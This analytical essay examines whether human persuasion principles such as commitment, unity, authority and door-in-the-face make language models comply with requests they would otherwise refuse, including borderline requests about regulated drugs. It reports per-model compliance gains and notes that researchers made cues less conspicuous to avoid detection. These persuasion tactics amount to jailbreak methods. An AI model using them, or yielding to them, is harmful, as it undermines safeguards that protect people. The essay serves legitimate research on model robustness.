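They also chose the substances more systematically. They took candidates from United States government lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, sorted them by pharmacological category, and ran a pilot on each. They then drew one substance per category from those that the models helped with only some of the time, which gave six target requests. This avoided most of the floor and ceiling problems of the GPT-4o pilot. However, the results describe requests near the boundary of refusal, where a prompt can make a difference, and may not hold for requests that a model always refuses.

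Each of the three models received each of the six requests with seven principles and two kinds of prompt, 500 times per combination:

$$3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000.$$

A judge model scored the replies on the study's three-level scale. Two people rated a sample of 70 conversations, and their ratings had a rank correlation of about .73 with the judge's. Some individual labels may therefore be wrong, but the errors would have to favour the persuasive prompts to create a difference between the groups. The headline rates combine partial and full compliance, so a reply counts as compliance even if it names some of the chemicals but withholds the quantities. This is a reasonable measure for studying refusals, but it doesn't show how often the model gave usable information.

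The table breaks down the overall rise from 35.3% to 51.3% by principle. The rates are averages over the three models and six substances, and the odds ratios come from these rounded rates. The last column compares each persuasive prompt with the direct request, which was the control for commitment in the researchers' published example.

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Rise (points) | Odds ratio | Difference from the direct request (points) |
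|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 | +36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 | −2 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 | +29 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 | −12 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 | +16 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 | −21 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 | −16 |

The consistency of these results is the best argument for the parahuman view. Psychologists had predicted the direction of each cue's effect, and compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly so in 19. The three companies train their models separately, so a quirk of one company's methods can't explain the pattern. The pattern also persisted when models reasoned before answering. Without psychology, an engineer would have had little reason to expect models to comply more often with a request attributed to a relative than with one attributed to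 a stranger.

However, the number of conversations makes the evidence look more precise than it is. With 9,000 conversations on each side of a comparison, chance alone moves the difference by no more than about 1.5 points either way, so even the 7-point effects are clearly real for the prompts tested. But the researchers wrote only one pair of prompts for each principle and used it with all three models. Repeating a prompt 500 times doesn't show whether another wording of the same principle would have the same effect. As a test of the principles, the study is therefore closer to seven trials than to 126,000. If each cue were equally likely to raise or lower compliance, all seven would raise it only once in 128 times, so the result is still respectable evidence that such cues tend to raise compliance.

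### How the commitment effect compares with human ones

Commitment accounts for a third of the total rise, and without it the average falls from 16 points to about 12. Its odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{0.83/0.17}{0.47/0.53} \approx 5.5.$$

Freedman and Fraser's home-visit experiment had an odds ratio of about 4, while later human averages are far lower (1.46 for door-in-the-face). The models' response to commitment therefore resembles the famous early result rather than the later averages. Their responses to the other six principles, with odds ratios from 1.4 to 2.7, are much closer to the typical human effect.

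A difference in method makes the models' commitment effect look large beside the human one. The rate for the home visit includes women who had refused the small request. In the model study, according to Jordan, the earlier compliance was scripted, so every conversation in the commitment group contained an acceptance and no early refusals reduced the effect.

The size of the effect also varies widely between models. Jordan reports that commitment raised GPT-5 mini's compliance from 32.7% to 65.8%, an odds ratio of about 4. The overall figures imply that the other two models rose from roughly 54% to 92% on average, an odds ratio of about 9. Results vary even more between single combinations of model, prompt and substance. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the unity prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% on one substance, although the average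 rise for unity was 22 points.

An odds ratio above 5 from a single wording isn't enough to count against the human account, but it suggests that something besides commitment may have contributed to the effect.

### The wording of the control prompts

The control prompts were meant to contain no principle of influence, and they all asked the same three models about the same six substances, but compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than the effect of commitment and much larger than any other effect in the table, so the neutral wording around a request mattered at least as much as the principle being tested.

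In a more extreme case from the preliminary study, GPT-4o mini complied with the bare drug request 0.7% of the time, but 99.9% of the time with the control prompt for liking, which opened with friendly remarks but didn't praise the model. Praise could hardly raise that rate, so the study's only null result, for liking on the drug request, was not evidence against the principle of liking. A principle can also look powerful because its control prompt happens to draw many refusals.

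The control prompts may have lowered compliance in the 2026 tests of unity and authority. In the published examples, both control prompts have an unknown woman make the request, and they produced 23% and 25% compliance. Replacing her with a sister raised the rate to 45%, and a famous scientist raised it to 35%. But the direct request, with no scene, succeeded 47% of the time. The models may have been reacting to a suspicious stranger, with the sister and the scientist merely seeming less suspicious. The scene itself could also have lowered compliance whoever was asking. Either way, users would have done no better with these tactics than by asking directly.

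The same is true of liking and reciprocity. Compared with the direct request, four of the seven persuasive prompts lowered compliance, and only commitment, social proof and scarcity raised it. The matched comparisons still show that the cue made a difference within a given framing, but they don't show whether using a principle will weaken a refusal. That also depends on the effect of the rest of the prompt, which the principle doesn't predict.

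Meincke and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn against ranking the principles because effects varied substantially with how each was worded. Comparing their two studies supports this warning. Authority was the second strongest principle in 2025, with a rise of 65.5 points, but only the fourth in 2026, with a rise of 10. Both the models and the wording had changed. In 2025 a well-known AI developer vouched for the user, whereas in 2026 the famous scientist made the request in person. Scarcity fell from third place to fifth. Some of the order stayed the same, with commitment first in both studies and liking and reciprocity last. Knowing which principle a prompt uses may therefore help predict how strong its effect will be, at least at the extremes.

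### When a model identifies the tactic

The models sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning. In the liking condition, one model wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when a newer model detects a tactic, the tactic backfires and compliance rates "plummet". They regard this as another human trait, since people also resist persuasion they recognise.

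To get around this resistance, the researchers made some of their cues less conspicuous, such as by moving the time pressure in the scarcity prompt to where it would attract less attention. This limits what the 21 rises out of 21 can show. If researchers revise a prompt because plainer versions provoke resistance, the final result shows that some wording of the principle works, but not that a typical wording would.

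The resistance also makes the principles harder to refute. If a cue raises compliance when the model does not detect it as persuasion and lowers compliance when the model does, either outcome fits the theory. The theory can be tested only if researchers predict beforehand which prompts a model will detect. They could show the model each prompt in a separate conversation and ask whether it contains an attempt at persuasion. The parahuman view would then predict that compliance falls for the prompts the model flags and rises for the rest.

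Detection may partly explain why the average effect fell from about 39 points in the first study to 16 in the second. Meincke and colleagues mention two causes, the newer reasoning models and the removal of the insult requests, which they consider easier. Removing the insults can't explain much of the drop, because the effect in the first study was almost as large for the drug request (38 points) as for the insult (39). The remaining possible explanations are the models, the wording, the choice of substances and the new scoring scale, which all changed together.

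Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely. All three companies have released newer models since the experiment, and its results don't show how those models respond. Jordan found that door-in-the-face has opposite effects across several of them. Both Wharton studies used only English text, so applying their findings to vision-language models also requires assuming that influence works the same way when part of the request is a picture.

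### Commitment or a related earlier exchange

In the published commitment example, the control conversation contains only the target request. In the other conversation, the model answers an easier request about a related substance before receiving the target request. Besides the model's earlier agreement, this exchange adds technical material on a neighbouring subject and an example of a question answered in full. Any of these could have raised compliance from 47% to 83%.

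Separating the effect of agreement from the effect of related material would take a control conversation that has a related earlier exchange but no agreement. The researchers had built something similar in the preliminary study, where the tests of scarcity and reciprocity had an opening exchange in both the persuasive and the control versions, and the model's first reply was identical in every conversation. The test of commitment had no such control in 2025. In 2026 each principle again had a single control, and the multiplication above accounts for every conversation, so there was no second one. Jordan notes that gradual escalation has often succeeded against text models in other research. But an escalating conversation also combines agreement with related material.

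The 2026 study allows one rough comparison, though it wasn't designed for that purpose. In the published reciprocity example, the user gives the model instructions for the same easier substance that appears in the commitment example, then makes the same target request. The related material comes from the user in the reciprocity example and from the model in the commitment example. When the user supplied it, compliance was 24% or 31%, depending on how much effort the user claimed to have put into it. Both figures are below the 47% for the direct request. When the model had written the material itself, compliance was 83%.

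The reciprocity prompts did worse than the direct request, which suggests that related material alone is not enough to weaken a refusal. This supports the commitment account and matches the telephone experiment's finding that contact without a favour achieves little. It is probably the best evidence in either study that the model's own earlier answer matters. But the reciprocity prompts also present the material as a gift and put everything into one message, whereas the commitment conversation has a user's question, a full answer in the model's turn and then a second question of the same form. A model could answer that second question because it has committed itself to helping, or because another full answer is the most likely continuation of the text.

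## The case that models continue the transcript and hold no commitment

In the 2026 Wharton experiment, models that had just answered an easier question were much more likely to answer a harder one. On the second view, this happens because each reply continues the transcript, and one full answer makes another likely. The model doesn't need to hold any commitment. Similarly, if a character in a half-written play has answered every question so far, a writer finishing the play would probably have the character answer the next one too, even though the writer has no duty to keep the character's promises.

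Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input and continues it, while its parameters stay the same. An earlier "yes" or "no" in the conversation is one such example.

If stated loosely, the view that models just continue the transcript can't be proved wrong, because every reply depends on the transcript and any effect of earlier turns counts as continuing it. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) favour the view but accept this point in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, writing that the context window "is a fact, not a rival hypothesis". To predict anything, the view has to specify what in the transcript matters. In one plausible version, an earlier turn matters only as evidence about the kind of conversation under way. Beyond that, it should make no difference whether the model produced the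 turn itself, or whether it did so freely or with effort.

### How earlier answers could add up

Suppose there are two kinds of conversation. In kind $H$ the assistant helps with requests like the target, and in kind $D$ it declines them. If the model's replies follow the evidence about which kind this is, Bayes' rule gives the odds after earlier replies $r_1, \dots, r_n$, treating each reply as a separate piece of evidence:

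$$\log\frac{P(H \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(D \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(D)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(r_i \mid H)}{P(r_i \mid D)}.$$

Each earlier compliance adds to the total and each earlier refusal subtracts from it. If all compliances carry the same weight $w_c$ and all refusals the same weight $w_r$, the chance $p$ of complying with the target request follows from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_c C - w_r R,$$

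where $C$ and $R$ count the earlier compliances and refusals, and $b$ is the log-odds for the direct request.

In an invented case, the model grants the direct request 20% of the time, so the odds start at 1 to 4. Each earlier compliance doubles the odds and each earlier refusal halves them. One compliance raises the rate to 33%, two raise it to 50% and three to 67%. A single refusal lowers it from 20% to 11%. But if the model grants the direct request only 1% of the time, three compliances raise the rate to just 7.5%. The same evidence therefore changes the rate much more for borderline requests than for requests that the model almost always refuses.

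The first formula shows why the weights are unlikely to be equal in practice. In the panel discussion example, an assistant that refuses to name the speaker will still describe the speaker's clothes. If it does so 99% of the time, and a more permissive assistant does so 99.9% of the time, the description adds less than 0.01 to the log-odds, which is almost no evidence about which assistant this is. Suppose the earlier request was instead to guess the speaker's employer from a blurred badge, and the permissive assistant grants it 90% of the time and the stricter one 30%. Granting that request triples the odds that this is the permissive assistant, and the chance of naming the speaker rises from 20% to 43%. On this view, an earlier answer weakens a refusal much more if a stricter assistant would have withheld it than if the question was harmless.

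A formula of this type fits real models well in a simpler setting. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist. Before each question they placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant's answers fitted the persona. The researchers had written these answers in, so the model had never given them. The log-odds of another fitting answer followed

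$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier exchanges, $\gamma$ sets the weight of the evidence and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose value. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for instance, four exchanges would count only twice as much as one.

A steady rise in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in probability, so the model's answers changed slowly at first, then abruptly, then levelled off. Across five personas, predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at .98 on average. Further tests used two other small open models.

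This is good evidence that invented answers can predictably shift later ones. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because the questions were yes-or-no and the effect built up over dozens of near-identical exchanges. The Wharton commitment prompt had one earlier exchange, which would have to add about 1.7 to the log-odds to explain a rise from 47% to 83%. That is more than the two doublings added in the invented example.

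### The essays about Putin

The best-known evidence that models do more than continue a transcript comes from the social psychologists Steven Lehr and Mahzarin Banaji and their colleagues, in *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025). They used the induced-compliance procedure from cognitive dissonance research, having GPT-4o write a favourable or hostile essay about Vladimir Putin or, as a control, an essay on the normal distribution. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point questions, including ones about his leadership and his effect on Russia.

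The ratings moved towards the essay anyway. In the first study, with 50 conversations per group, the favourable essay raised them by $d$ = 2.16 compared with the control, and the hostile essay lowered them by 1.80. The 2024 replication with human students found a shift of 0.26.

The second study had 900 conversations and varied choice. Half the prompts told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. The other half simply ordered one kind. Choice increased the shift in both directions:

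| Essay | Shift from control when ordered ($d$) | Shift from control with a choice ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Hostile | 1.37 | 1.83 |

Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that when GPT-4o freely chose which essay to write, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 scale points higher after a favourable essay than after a hostile one. The researchers found the same result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

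Lehr and colleagues had anticipated a simpler explanation, that praise for Putin in the transcript makes further praise more likely, which they called a "context window effect". They argued that this effect would be the same whether or not the model had chosen its essay. They also considered whether free choice had produced more persuasive essays, so they had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human self, though they called it a form of mimicry and did not claim that the model is conscious.

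However, about three quarters of the shift occurred even without choice. When GPT-4o was told which kind of essay to write, its average ratings after the two kinds were 1.76 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.32 when it had a choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is unusual compared with human research and may reflect a separate context effect.

Cummins and colleagues tested whether the model had to write the essay itself. They repeated the first study three times, either letting GPT-4o write the essay or supplying one in the user's message. One version used the chat interface and another OpenAI's programming interface. The third put the whole exchange into a single message and labelled the essay as the work of the model or the user. The ratings moved towards the essay's position in every condition. Cummins and colleagues saw no need to explain this by dissonance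 or a self, because a model that shifts after reading someone else's essay has no inconsistency of its own to resolve.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues said they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they rejected the charge that they had treated it as a person. They also presented new data that they said "invalidate" their critics' evidence.

The original objection has two gaps in any case. The three repetitions show that the effect appears under both authors, so authorship isn't necessary for it, but the effect may still be larger under one of them. The repetitions also left out the second study, so they can't explain why choice increased the shift.

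The effect of choice is also compatible with the transcript view, though, if the words about choice count as evidence of the writer's attitude. Someone who volunteers to praise a politician probably likes him, while someone ordered to do so may not. A model that continues the transcript accordingly will rate the politician higher after a voluntary essay. Bem's self-perception theory explains the effect in people in much the same way. The two prompts also differed in more than choice, since only one explained which essay would help the researchers.

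### A first answer, shown or hidden

Experimenters can remove a model's earlier answer from the transcript to see what it would say without it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to measure how much a model's first answer affects its second.

The researchers asked Google's open model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, and recorded its answer and the probability it gave to each option. A second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out. Gemma then gave a final answer. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could combine every kind of advice with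 every question.

The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first, in the main experiment and in two variations.

| Test | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Main experiment, opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

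When the advice contradicted the model's first answer, the odds that the model kept that answer were about nine times as high if the answer was visible. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep a visible answer.

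Simple copying doesn't explain this. In another test, the model was asked which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong number. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct one. A planted answer has limited influence when the error is easy to detect. The test with invented cities also rules out the explanation that models generally give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts learned in training, because the latitudes were in the prompt too and a visible answer still mattered.

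The last row of the table is the hardest for the transcript view to explain. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, seeing that answer made no significant difference. If a visible answer were merely an example to continue, or a hint about the right option, it should have had some influence whoever gave it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from a drive for self-consistency.

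A defender of the transcript view can reply that the attribution is also text. In human writing, people defend their own answers more than those of strangers, and a model that has learned this pattern will continue it. But Meincke and colleagues explain parahuman behaviour in nearly the same way. A defender who accepts this explanation no longer disagrees with them about whether models behave consistently, only about what to call it.

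The conflict with Cummins and colleagues may come from what the earlier text contained. An essay contains reasons and has a tone, both of which can influence later replies whoever wrote it. The letter "b" contains no reasons, so the main information available is who wrote it. A model's earlier answer to a borderline request resembles both, since it contains usable material and shows that the assistant complied. Neither experiment measured refusals, so it is uncertain which result applies to them.

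Consistency was only one of the influences on Gemma. Opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it would have lowered an ideal Bayesian reasoner's, while supporting advice changed it by roughly the right amount. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually changed its answer even if the opposing adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss, unless its initial confidence was above 77%. Even when its first answer was visible, it changed its answer 39.2% of the time after opposing advice, so a visible commitment offers limited protection against disagreement.

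### What refusal looks like inside a model

If a refusal depends on evidence in the transcript, something inside the model should rise or fall with that evidence. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a candidate by comparing models' activations, the vectors computed at each token of a prompt, for harmful and harmless requests. A single direction distinguished the two. Removing that direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

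Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, show that this picture was too simple. They used eleven sets of prompts, covering harmful requests but also incomplete questions, tasks beyond a model's abilities and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each set they took the average activation for prompts that called for a refusal, subtracted the average for ordinary prompts, and scaled the result to get a direction $r$. They then added it to the model's activation $x$ with strength $\alpha$:

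$$x' = x + \alpha r.$$

The directions differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, as if every direction controlled the same setting, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

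The single knob resembles the log-odds in the formula above. Bigelow and colleagues found a more direct link in their persona experiments, where they also added a direction to the model's activations. The effect of this push and the effect of earlier exchanges simply summed:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

with $m$ for the strength of the push and $a$ for the model's sensitivity to it. A stronger push towards the persona meant that fewer examples were enough to tip the model over. If refusals work in the same way, training sets the starting point and each earlier turn moves the model towards or away from refusing. But the researchers showed this for personas in small models, and a human-like drive for consistency could act on the same quantity.

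One harmless exchange appears to change that quantity very little. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, uses an internal signal to detect requests that a model should refuse. The signal detected 93.0% of harmful prompts presented alone and 89.5% when a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer came first. The transcript view predicts this small drop because any assistant would have given the earlier answer. However, the test measured the signal, not the final reply, and its prompts were openly harmful. An earlier turn could more easily change the outcome in the Wharton experiment, where the requests were borderline.

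Longer conversations can have much larger effects. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers. After they replayed a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious, the direction reversed for questions about the model's consciousness, so that the denials the researchers counted as factual now registered as false. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. On basic science it fell only from 99.0% to 95.0%, so the effect was mainly limited to the subject of the conversation. A direction for ethical judgements also reversed in a simpler test, where the user declared it "opposite day" and the transcript contained a few inverted answers.

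The researchers replayed an existing script of the consciousness conversation with Gemma in the role of the AI. This produced changes similar to those from a real conversation with Gemma along the same lines, which supports the idea that the transcript of an agreement is enough to affect a model. In a scripted debate between an AI that claimed to be conscious and one that denied it, the direction flipped each time the model switched parts. A person who had committed to one side would not normally switch with every line.

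The change was much smaller when the AI's turn contained a science-fiction story about a conscious language model, so content alone was not enough to produce the full effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore describe the changes as role play rather than changes of belief. On this account, the model follows the character the conversation has given it, and that character can tell a story without claiming anything about itself. This is a better version of the transcript view than one based on repeated words, because it explains why it matters who is speaking. It would also explain Kumaran's result, since an answer from another model gives no information about the character.

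The researchers tested few conversations and did not show that the reversed directions caused the answers. They also found that steering a model along the same direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A refusal direction identified from single requests may therefore not mean the same thing twenty turns later, which limits how far the findings about a single refusal direction extend to long conversations.

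*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the reasoning a model writes before answering also helps determine whether it refuses or complies. For some prompts, different passages of reasoning led to opposite outcomes, while repeated replies to the same passage nearly always agreed. To find where the outcome emerged, the researchers cut such passages off after each sentence and had the model finish each shortened version ten times. In these cases, the model's earlier sentences influence its later ones within a single turn, before it has told the user anything that could commit it to an answer.

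### The human ingredients of commitment

The transcript serves as a model's memory of what it agreed to, and it is more exact than human memory but easier to erase. When Kumaran and colleagues hid both Gemma's first answer and the advice, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, with no sign of the inflation that came from seeing its answer. Deleting the earlier turns should remove a commitment completely, unless the application has saved notes or reasoning elsewhere.

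Models have a partial counterpart to free choice, since they can refuse and sometimes do on borderline requests. But the choice in the Putin study was a sentence in the prompt, and the researchers steered the model towards one essay in both conditions. The study therefore shows only that the model responds to a description of choice.

The case that publicity matters for models is weaker. A person who breaks a promise made in front of others risks their disapproval. A model's reply always has a reader, but the model carries no reputation from one conversation to the next, and the user who saw it agree has no leverage over it. A prompt that describes an audience might still have an effect, because models learn from text in which people care how they look to others, but neither Lehr's group nor Kumaran's tested this.

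The two views are easiest to confuse when considering effort. People tend to value something more when they have worked for it. A model that writes a long answer uses more computation but doesn't get tired, though the answer does leave more text in the transcript. Freedman and Fraser's telephone respondents complied more if they had completed a small task than if they had only promised to. If models show the same pattern, the extra text may be the reason. A fair test would include the same amount of related text in both conditions.

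Identity is the part of human commitment most likely to have a counterpart in models. Developers train models to play a particular assistant, and Gemma kept an answer more often when the prompt presented that answer as Gemma's own. But the debate between two AIs suggests that this identity belongs to the role and changes with it. Human-like consistency also does not appear in every setting. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), researchers put simulated people through three classic experiments on attitude change. They built some of these agents around an explicit theory, such as dissonance or self-perception, but a minimal agent without one showed no attitude change in any condition. If language models reliably reproduced this part of human psychology by themselves, the minimal agent should have changed too.

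### Where the two views differ

Some observations that seem to decide between the two views are compatible with both. Both allow an invented agreement to work if the transcript labels it as the model's, because the model has no other record to check. Both also predict that deleting the agreement ends its effect, and both can accommodate a larger effect after a free choice. The table lists observations on which the views differ, using the version of the transcript view in which only the evidence about the conversation matters.

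| Change to the conversation | If the model continues the transcript | If the model responds as people do |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript attributes the earlier answer to another assistant | Most of the effect remains | The commitment effect disappears |
| The earlier request is one that any assistant would grant | Almost no effect | Compliance with the target request rises |
| The earlier favour concerns an unrelated topic | Almost no effect | A smaller rise, as with the unrelated petition in the road-sign experiment |
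| The user says that other people will read the answers | Little effect if the earlier turns are the same | The earlier agreement has a stronger effect |
| The model refuses a large but harmless request, and the user asks for a smaller one | Compliance falls | Compliance rises |

The first row needs careful interpretation, because another assistant's compliance could also act as social proof. If compliance stayed high after the label changed, the model might be following an example or responding to social proof.

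The last row is the clearest test because the views predict opposite effects. In the formula, an earlier refusal always makes compliance less likely. The test would need harmless requests that models often decline, because the door-in-the-face effect also reversed in people who considered the request wrong.

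## The case that the name of a tactic predicts little

The first two views make opposite predictions about door-in-the-face. In August 2026, Jordan tried the tactic on nine commercial models. Four became more likely to grant the smaller request, three became less likely and two hardly changed, a split that neither view predicts.

The third view does allow for it. If the outcome depends on the model's family, the kind of answer the user wants and the wording of the test, nobody can tell from the psychological label alone whether compliance will rise or fall.

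### The same retreat on nine models

In each of Jordan's 60 target requests, the user asks which member of a class of real institutions, such as airlines or advertising agencies, most deserves a certain criticism. The user asks for a single name and says that an opinion will do. When models decline, the reason given is usually that the answer would be a guess. Two AI coders who read the refusals agreed on this reason for 53 of the 60 requests.

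Each target request also has a larger version, which asks the model to rank every institution in the class, present the ranking as objectively correct and call anyone who disagrees a fool. The smaller request drops all three demands. Every conversation ended with the smaller request, and only the opening differed:

- **Direct request:** nothing came before it.
- **Harmless question:** the model first answered a neutral factual question about the same class of institutions.
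- **Related refusal:** the user first made the larger version of the same request, which the model was expected to refuse.
- **Unrelated refusal:** the user first made the larger version of a request on another topic.

Jordan ran each request ten times per condition on each model, so each rate in the table comes from 600 conversations. The models wrote their own earlier replies, whereas the Wharton commitment test used scripted ones.

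| Model | Direct request (%) | After a harmless question (%) | After an unrelated refusal (%) | After a related refusal (%) | Related refusal minus direct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 | +5.2 |
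| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −23.0 |

The column for unrelated refusals comes from a second set of conversations, in which Jordan also remeasured the direct request and the related refusal. Each of those repeated rates was within 2.1 points of the original, so the split between models isn't noise.

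The effects are also large. Opus 5's rise in compliance has an odds ratio of about 4.6, close to that of the original human experiment and far above the average in later human studies. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of compliance fell by a factor of about 19. The two models started from similar rates, so a difference in baseline can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. On 29 of the 60 requests, the retreat raised Opus 5's compliance and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's. It raised compliance in both models on only two requests and lowered it in both on none.

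Capability doesn't explain the pattern either. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5, but its compliance rose less, and compliance fell for the most capable OpenAI and Google models in the test. The developer is a better predictor, since all four models whose compliance rose are Anthropic's, but Haiku 4.5 is also Anthropic's and its compliance fell by 16 points. "Family" therefore has to mean something narrower than the developer, and with only nine models, it describes the results more than it explains them.

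The choice of requests may have favoured Opus 5. Jordan kept only requests that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts, so all of them lie near the point where that model changes its answer. Requests chosen the same way for Gemini 3.1 Pro might have shown a gain for that model too.

Opus 5's result is also a less pure case of door-in-the-face than the table suggests. The model clearly refused the larger request in only 57.5% of these conversations. In many of the others it gave part or all of the ranking, and once it had ranked the airlines, it only had to repeat one name to meet the smaller request. It granted the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a clear refusal and almost always otherwise. These figures imply that about 63% of its compliant replies followed a larger request that it hadn't clearly refused.

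The rise doesn't depend on those conversations. When Jordan counted only clear refusals, the average rise across the 49 remaining requests was still 33.7 points, or 27.0 when every conversation is weighted equally. A weakness of this check is that it selects conversations by how the model behaved in them.

### Earlier turns without a concession

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. This was the most surprising result, because the human account predicts a rise and the transcript account predicts almost no change. The drop was statistically significant on seven models. The other two had granted the direct request less than 7% of the time, so their compliance had little room to fall.

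Results for GPT-5 mini show that the label "foot-in-the-door" predicts little about compliance. The Wharton group and Jordan tested the same fixed version of this model. An easier question that the model had already answered raised compliance by 33.1 points in the Wharton commitment test but lowered it by 34.5 points in Jordan's test.

Several differences between the two tests could each account for some of the gap in their results, but none of them is part of the principle of commitment and consistency. The Wharton group's easier question asked for the same kind of content as its target request, which was about regulated substances. Jordan's easier question asked for neutral facts, and the target request then asked for a judgement about institutions. The Wharton group also had GPT-5 mini grade the replies, including its own, and counted partial answers as compliance, which Jordan did not.

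A defender of the transcript view could say that a neutral factual answer is evidence of a conversation in which the assistant sticks to facts, so a request for an opinion no longer fits. This is plausible, but it explains the result only after the fact. Harmless questions also don't always lower compliance, since they had no clear effect when Jordan repeated the test with requests from public test sets.

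Whether door-in-the-face appears to work depends on the baseline. Haiku 4.5 granted the smaller request 13.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.8% when asked directly and 0.3% after a harmless question. The tactic looks like a success relative to the harmless question but is a clear failure relative to the direct request. Using the harmless question as the baseline would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models.

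The unrelated refusal shows the effect of a refusal when the user makes no concession. It raised compliance with the next request by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 points on Opus 4.5. Jordan suggests that declining something extreme may make a modest request look reasonable by contrast. The unrelated refusal lowered compliance by 11.8 to 30.5 points on five other models and had no clear effect on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Much of the difference between models is therefore in how they react to any earlier refusal.

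But the related refusal led to more compliance than the unrelated one on all nine models. The advantage ranged from 0.7 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.8 on Sonnet 5 and was statistically significant on seven models. Even Haiku 4.5, on which the tactic failed, complied 12.3 points more often after a related refusal. This favours the human account, in which the concession itself matters. The principle also predicts that the whole tactic will beat asking directly, which was wrong for several models.

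However, the advantage might not come from the concession. An unrelated refusal also involves a change of subject, which could lower compliance by itself. Jordan would have needed a condition that opened with a harmless question on an unrelated topic to separate the two effects. Partial answers to the related request, which may already contain the name the user wants, explain little of the advantage. Leaving out conversations in which the model didn't refuse changed it by at most 3.7 points.

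Nothing in the replies suggests that the falls in some models happened because they recognised the tactic. The Wharton group reports that detection makes persuasion backfire, but none of the 5,400 final replies in Jordan's door-in-the-face condition mentions a persuasion tactic. A model might still recognise one without saying so.

### What the user wants the model to produce

Opinions about airlines are an unusual thing to refuse, so Jordan used ten public test sets to see whether the effect carries over to more typical refusals. For six of the models, Jordan kept the requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which gave 399 model-request pairs. Jordan tested each pair once under each of the four conditions.

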